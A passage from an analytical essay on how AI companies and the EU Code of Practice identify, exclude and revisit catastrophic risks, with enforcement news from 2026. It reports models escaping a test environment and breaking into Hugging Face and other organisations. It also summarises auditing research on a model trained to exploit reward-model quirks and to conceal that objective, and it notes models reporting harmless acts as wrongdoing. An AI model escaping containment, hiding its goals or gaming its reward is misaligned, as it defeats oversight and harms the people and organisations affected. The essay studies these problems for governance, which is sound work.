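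The code is stricter about when a company must reopen an assessment. A company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. A serious incident or near miss can also require an update, even if it involved another company's similar model. For its most capable models, a company generally has to send an update at least every six months.

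A full reassessment starts again with identifying risks, so companies can reconsider candidate risks they excluded earlier. However, they don't need to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". An exclusion can therefore carry over from one report to the next without anyone rereading the argument for it.

The public sees even less than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised the chapter for allowing so little outside scrutiny.

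### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

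Two incidents from that summer have become the first test of these powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had guided the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about it from a company's blog, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). In the other incident, Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

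*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking the companies how they had changed their risk assessments in response. By early December the Commission was still studying their replies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January.

People familiar with the matter, cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But the AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Under the code, companies should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. That supports the Commission's view, although a voluntary code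 can't extend the law it is based on.

Whatever the Commission decides, these cases will reveal little about how well companies compile their own lists, because loss of control and cyberattacks are among the four fixed risks that the companies had to assess anyway. The Commission has not published a decision on whether any company's own list was adequate. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

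The AI Office may also lack the people to check. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. They had also warned in 2025 that "it is nobody's job" at the Office to scan the frontier of AI for new developments. That has improved somewhat, since the Office presented a survey of AI capabilities and incidents to its advisers in November 2026. But an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

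### OpenAI and "unknown unknowns"

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called its tracked categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to a continuous search for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified. It assigned the search to its Preparedness team, which was to follow new research, watch for misuse of OpenAI's models, and report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and its board. To propose a new category, the team had to write a case for the change, including the evidence against it.

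This was a good procedure because it had an owner, a schedule and a route to a decision. Its sources were less promising, because published research and observed misuse mostly reveal risks that somebody outside the company has already noticed. Searching them can keep a list up to date but is less likely to find a risk nobody has thought of. The monthly reports were also internal, so outsiders can't tell whether the search contributed to any later change, such as the decision to list sandbagging as a Research Category.

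OpenAI's April 2025 framework omits the earlier section on unknown unknowns. OpenAI says it identifies risks through a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. The periodic reviews of the Research Categories also remain from the original commitment, but they cover risks that OpenAI has already named. The framework no longer assigns one team to look continually for new risk categories and report on them every month.

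The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 doesn't restore it. The framework covers four kinds of risk, the same four that the EU code makes compulsory. The code also requires OpenAI to compile its own list of risks. If OpenAI has done so, none of those risks has its own heading in the framework.

### Anthropic's criteria for choosing threats

Anthropic publishes more about how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that each Risk Report will document the company's criteria. The February 2026 report lists factors such as the size of the damage and the difficulty of getting early warning.

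When a company publishes its criteria for choosing risks, outsiders can use them to argue for including another risk. For example, a critic could say that people losing the ability to check AI systems' work could do great damage, that AI clearly adds to the danger, and that early warning would be hard to get. Anthropic might answer that the scenario has no close historical precedent, or that other processes are better suited to it. But the critic can't find out whether Anthropic has already considered the risk, because the policy requires it to publish the criteria and the threats it chose, but not the ones it rejected.

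Reviewers inside and outside Anthropic could notice a missing threat. The company asks its staff to comment on each draft report, including any gaps in the analysis, and sends the comments to its chief executive and later to its board. It also shares the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which gives many people the chance to object. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish their comments.

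Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers models that cross the capability threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic's policy page. The reviewer must comment on whether the report contains enough information "to assess the identified risks", the quality of its reasoning, any disagreements and ways to reduce the risks.

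None of these topics covers whether the list of threats is complete. A reviewer could still raise this as a disagreement, because the report has to explain how Anthropic chose its threats. Reviewers would be much more likely to raise it if asked a direct question, such as which threat they would have added.

### Testing without a list of harms

Most tests of AI models check for something specific, such as help with a known weapon. In open-ended testing, people or AI systems explore a model and report anything that seems wrong. The European Commission's chapter requires some such testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But the requirement applies to each risk a company has already identified, so testers exploring a model's hacking ability may come across an unrelated danger, but only by chance.

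Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find a problem without being told what it was. They trained a model on invented research papers about the "reward model", the software that scores a chatbot's answers during training. According to the papers, this software gave higher scores to answers with odd features, such as recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks. It began to do whatever it believed would score well, including things they had never rewarded, and it learned not to admit this.

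Four teams that didn't know how the researchers had trained the model then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three of them found the hidden objective by searching the training data, trying to provoke behaviour that would reveal it, and examining the model's internal workings. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its training data or internals.

The result is encouraging, but the teams had an easier task than a real auditor. They knew there was something to find, and the researchers had planted a single objective that left traces in the data. A real model may have several faults or none, so an auditor who finds nothing doesn't know when to stop. The experience of the team that failed is relevant to outside reviewers, many of whom can do little more than talk to a model. But only one team had such limited access, so the study can't show how much that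 mattered.

AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent. The agent, working alone, found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. A second system that combined findings from many parallel attempts succeeded 42% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but if the attempts had been independent, just four would have had a 43% chance of including a success (1 − 0.87⁴). There were many more than four, so the agents probably tended to miss the same things, or the second system failed to recognise some correct answers. Either problem would limit how much a company can gain by running more copies of the same auditor. More recent models may do better than these 2025 agents, but copies of a stronger model can also miss the same things.

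The way testers record their findings can reintroduce a fixed list of risks. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to question another and a third to score the conversations. In the first study, researchers gave it 111 starting instructions and tested 14 models. They noticed that some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. But people wrote the instructions, and the third model scored each conversation on qualities chosen in advance, such as deception. Someone still has to read the conversations to spot a problem that has no score. Even then, that person's impression may not affect the decision to release a model, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

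### What incident reports feed back

Real incidents can add categories that neither researchers nor AI systems thought of, such as La Malfa and colleagues' category for geopolitical and security risks. The EU code requires companies to consider incidents and near misses when they compile their lists of risks. Companies can also learn from ordinary use. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing people's use of a model after release can support risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

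The AI Incident Database keeps the news reports behind each entry and lets different groups classify the same incidents in their own ways. As with the MIT repository, people can therefore re-sort the entries when a new kind of harm appears.

The EU's incident report also preserves detail, because it has no fixed list of causes. A company describes the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the factors behind the model's output and any related pattern of near misses. The main loss happens earlier, when the company decides whether anything needs reporting. The code sets deadlines for four groups of serious incidents:

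| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These groups are broad, but each covers harm that has already happened and that someone has connected to a model. At the engineering firm, nothing would qualify until a structure failed. Near misses would give little warning, because only someone who could recognise the mistake would notice one. After a collapse, the form would have fields for the model's outputs and the safeguard failures that led to it. An investigator could mention that no one at the firm was able to check the calculations, but the form has no field about the people who reviewed the model's work.

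Outside evaluators can look for risks before an incident happens. Under the European Commission's chapter, signatories generally have to give an adequate number of them free access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But this access, like the open-ended testing, is organised around risks that the company has already identified, so a researcher who suspects an unlisted risk has a weaker claim to access. They could instead use the AI Office's new complaint tool, which is open to anyone, or its confidential whistleblower channel if they work with the company.

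### An example of an exclusion record

The company, people and decision in the following example entry are invented. The risk it covers is that people lose the ability to check AI systems' work.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Organisations rely on AI for skilled work and, over about 15 years, lose the people who can tell whether it is right. Reviewers still approve the work. |
| Source | Staff workshop, June 2026. Related entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository under overreliance and loss of human agency. |
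| Decision and date | Excluded from the catastrophic-risk assessment on 14 September 2026. Next review by September 2027. |
| Reason | No test of a model measures this risk, and safeguards on one model would not prevent it. We expect professional regulators to notice the decline in time to respond. |
| Dissent | Two of nine assessors disagreed. They think that regulators will lose the same skills and may not notice. |
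| Owner | Head of risk monitoring, with a named deputy. |
| Reopen if | Reviewers at partner firms, working without AI, find fewer than 26 of 40 planted errors in a yearly test; a professional regulator says it can no longer staff independent checks; or an accident inquiry finds that reviewers could not have caught an AI system's mistake. |

The conditions for reopening the risk are based on the assumption behind its exclusion. The company excluded it because it expects regulators to notice a decline, so it should reconsider the risk if regulators can't.

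The planted-error test also needs a sensible threshold for reopening the entry. Suppose reviewers currently find 80% of errors, and the entry is reopened if they find fewer than 26 of 40 planted errors. At their current rate, they would find 32 on average and have less than a 1% chance of falling below 26. If their rate fell to 60%, the test would have about a 68% chance of reopening the entry that year, and about a 90% chance within two years if the rate stayed there. A smaller test would be cheaper, but it would either miss more declines or raise more false alarms. The test covers only a few firms, and firms that agree to take part may be unusually careful.

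Most of these fields already exist in some form in AI practice, but not in one place and seldom for excluded risks. Dates are the most common. The EU code requires a version number, a date and an explanation for each change to a company's framework, and Anthropic keeps a similar log for its policy. OpenAI describes its Research Categories and gave reasons for removing persuasion. The MIT repository records the page each risk came from.

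Rules about who is responsible for a risk are well developed for risks that a company has accepted as its own. Under the EU code, executives in charge of research or products should manage the risks these create, and a different executive without such duties should monitor how they do it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, turns this into a detailed checklist. But these rules don't require anyone to keep watching a risk once the company has decided that it is not systemic. The invented entry gives that job to the head of monitoring, because the head of a product has a reason to leave such an entry closed.

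Dissent is the field with the least support. OpenAI's 2023 framework asked for evidence against a proposed change, and Anthropic's outside reviewers have to publish their disagreements. Neither practice attaches an objection to the particular excluded risk it concerns, where a later reader would find it. Recording dissent takes only a sentence or two, but staff may hesitate to be named, so the entry gives a number instead of names.

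The EU code comes closest to providing a way to reopen excluded risks. It requires a company to state what would undermine its case for releasing a model, and the company could also state what would undermine its case for excluding each risk.

Companies have a reason to resist recording the risks they exclude. If one later causes harm, the record shows that they knew about it, and the people harmed could use it in court. The EU code deals with a similar fear about incidents by stating that reporting one "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but it has no such statement for excluded risks. The Commission could add one when it revises the code. The drafting chairs suggested a review about every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.
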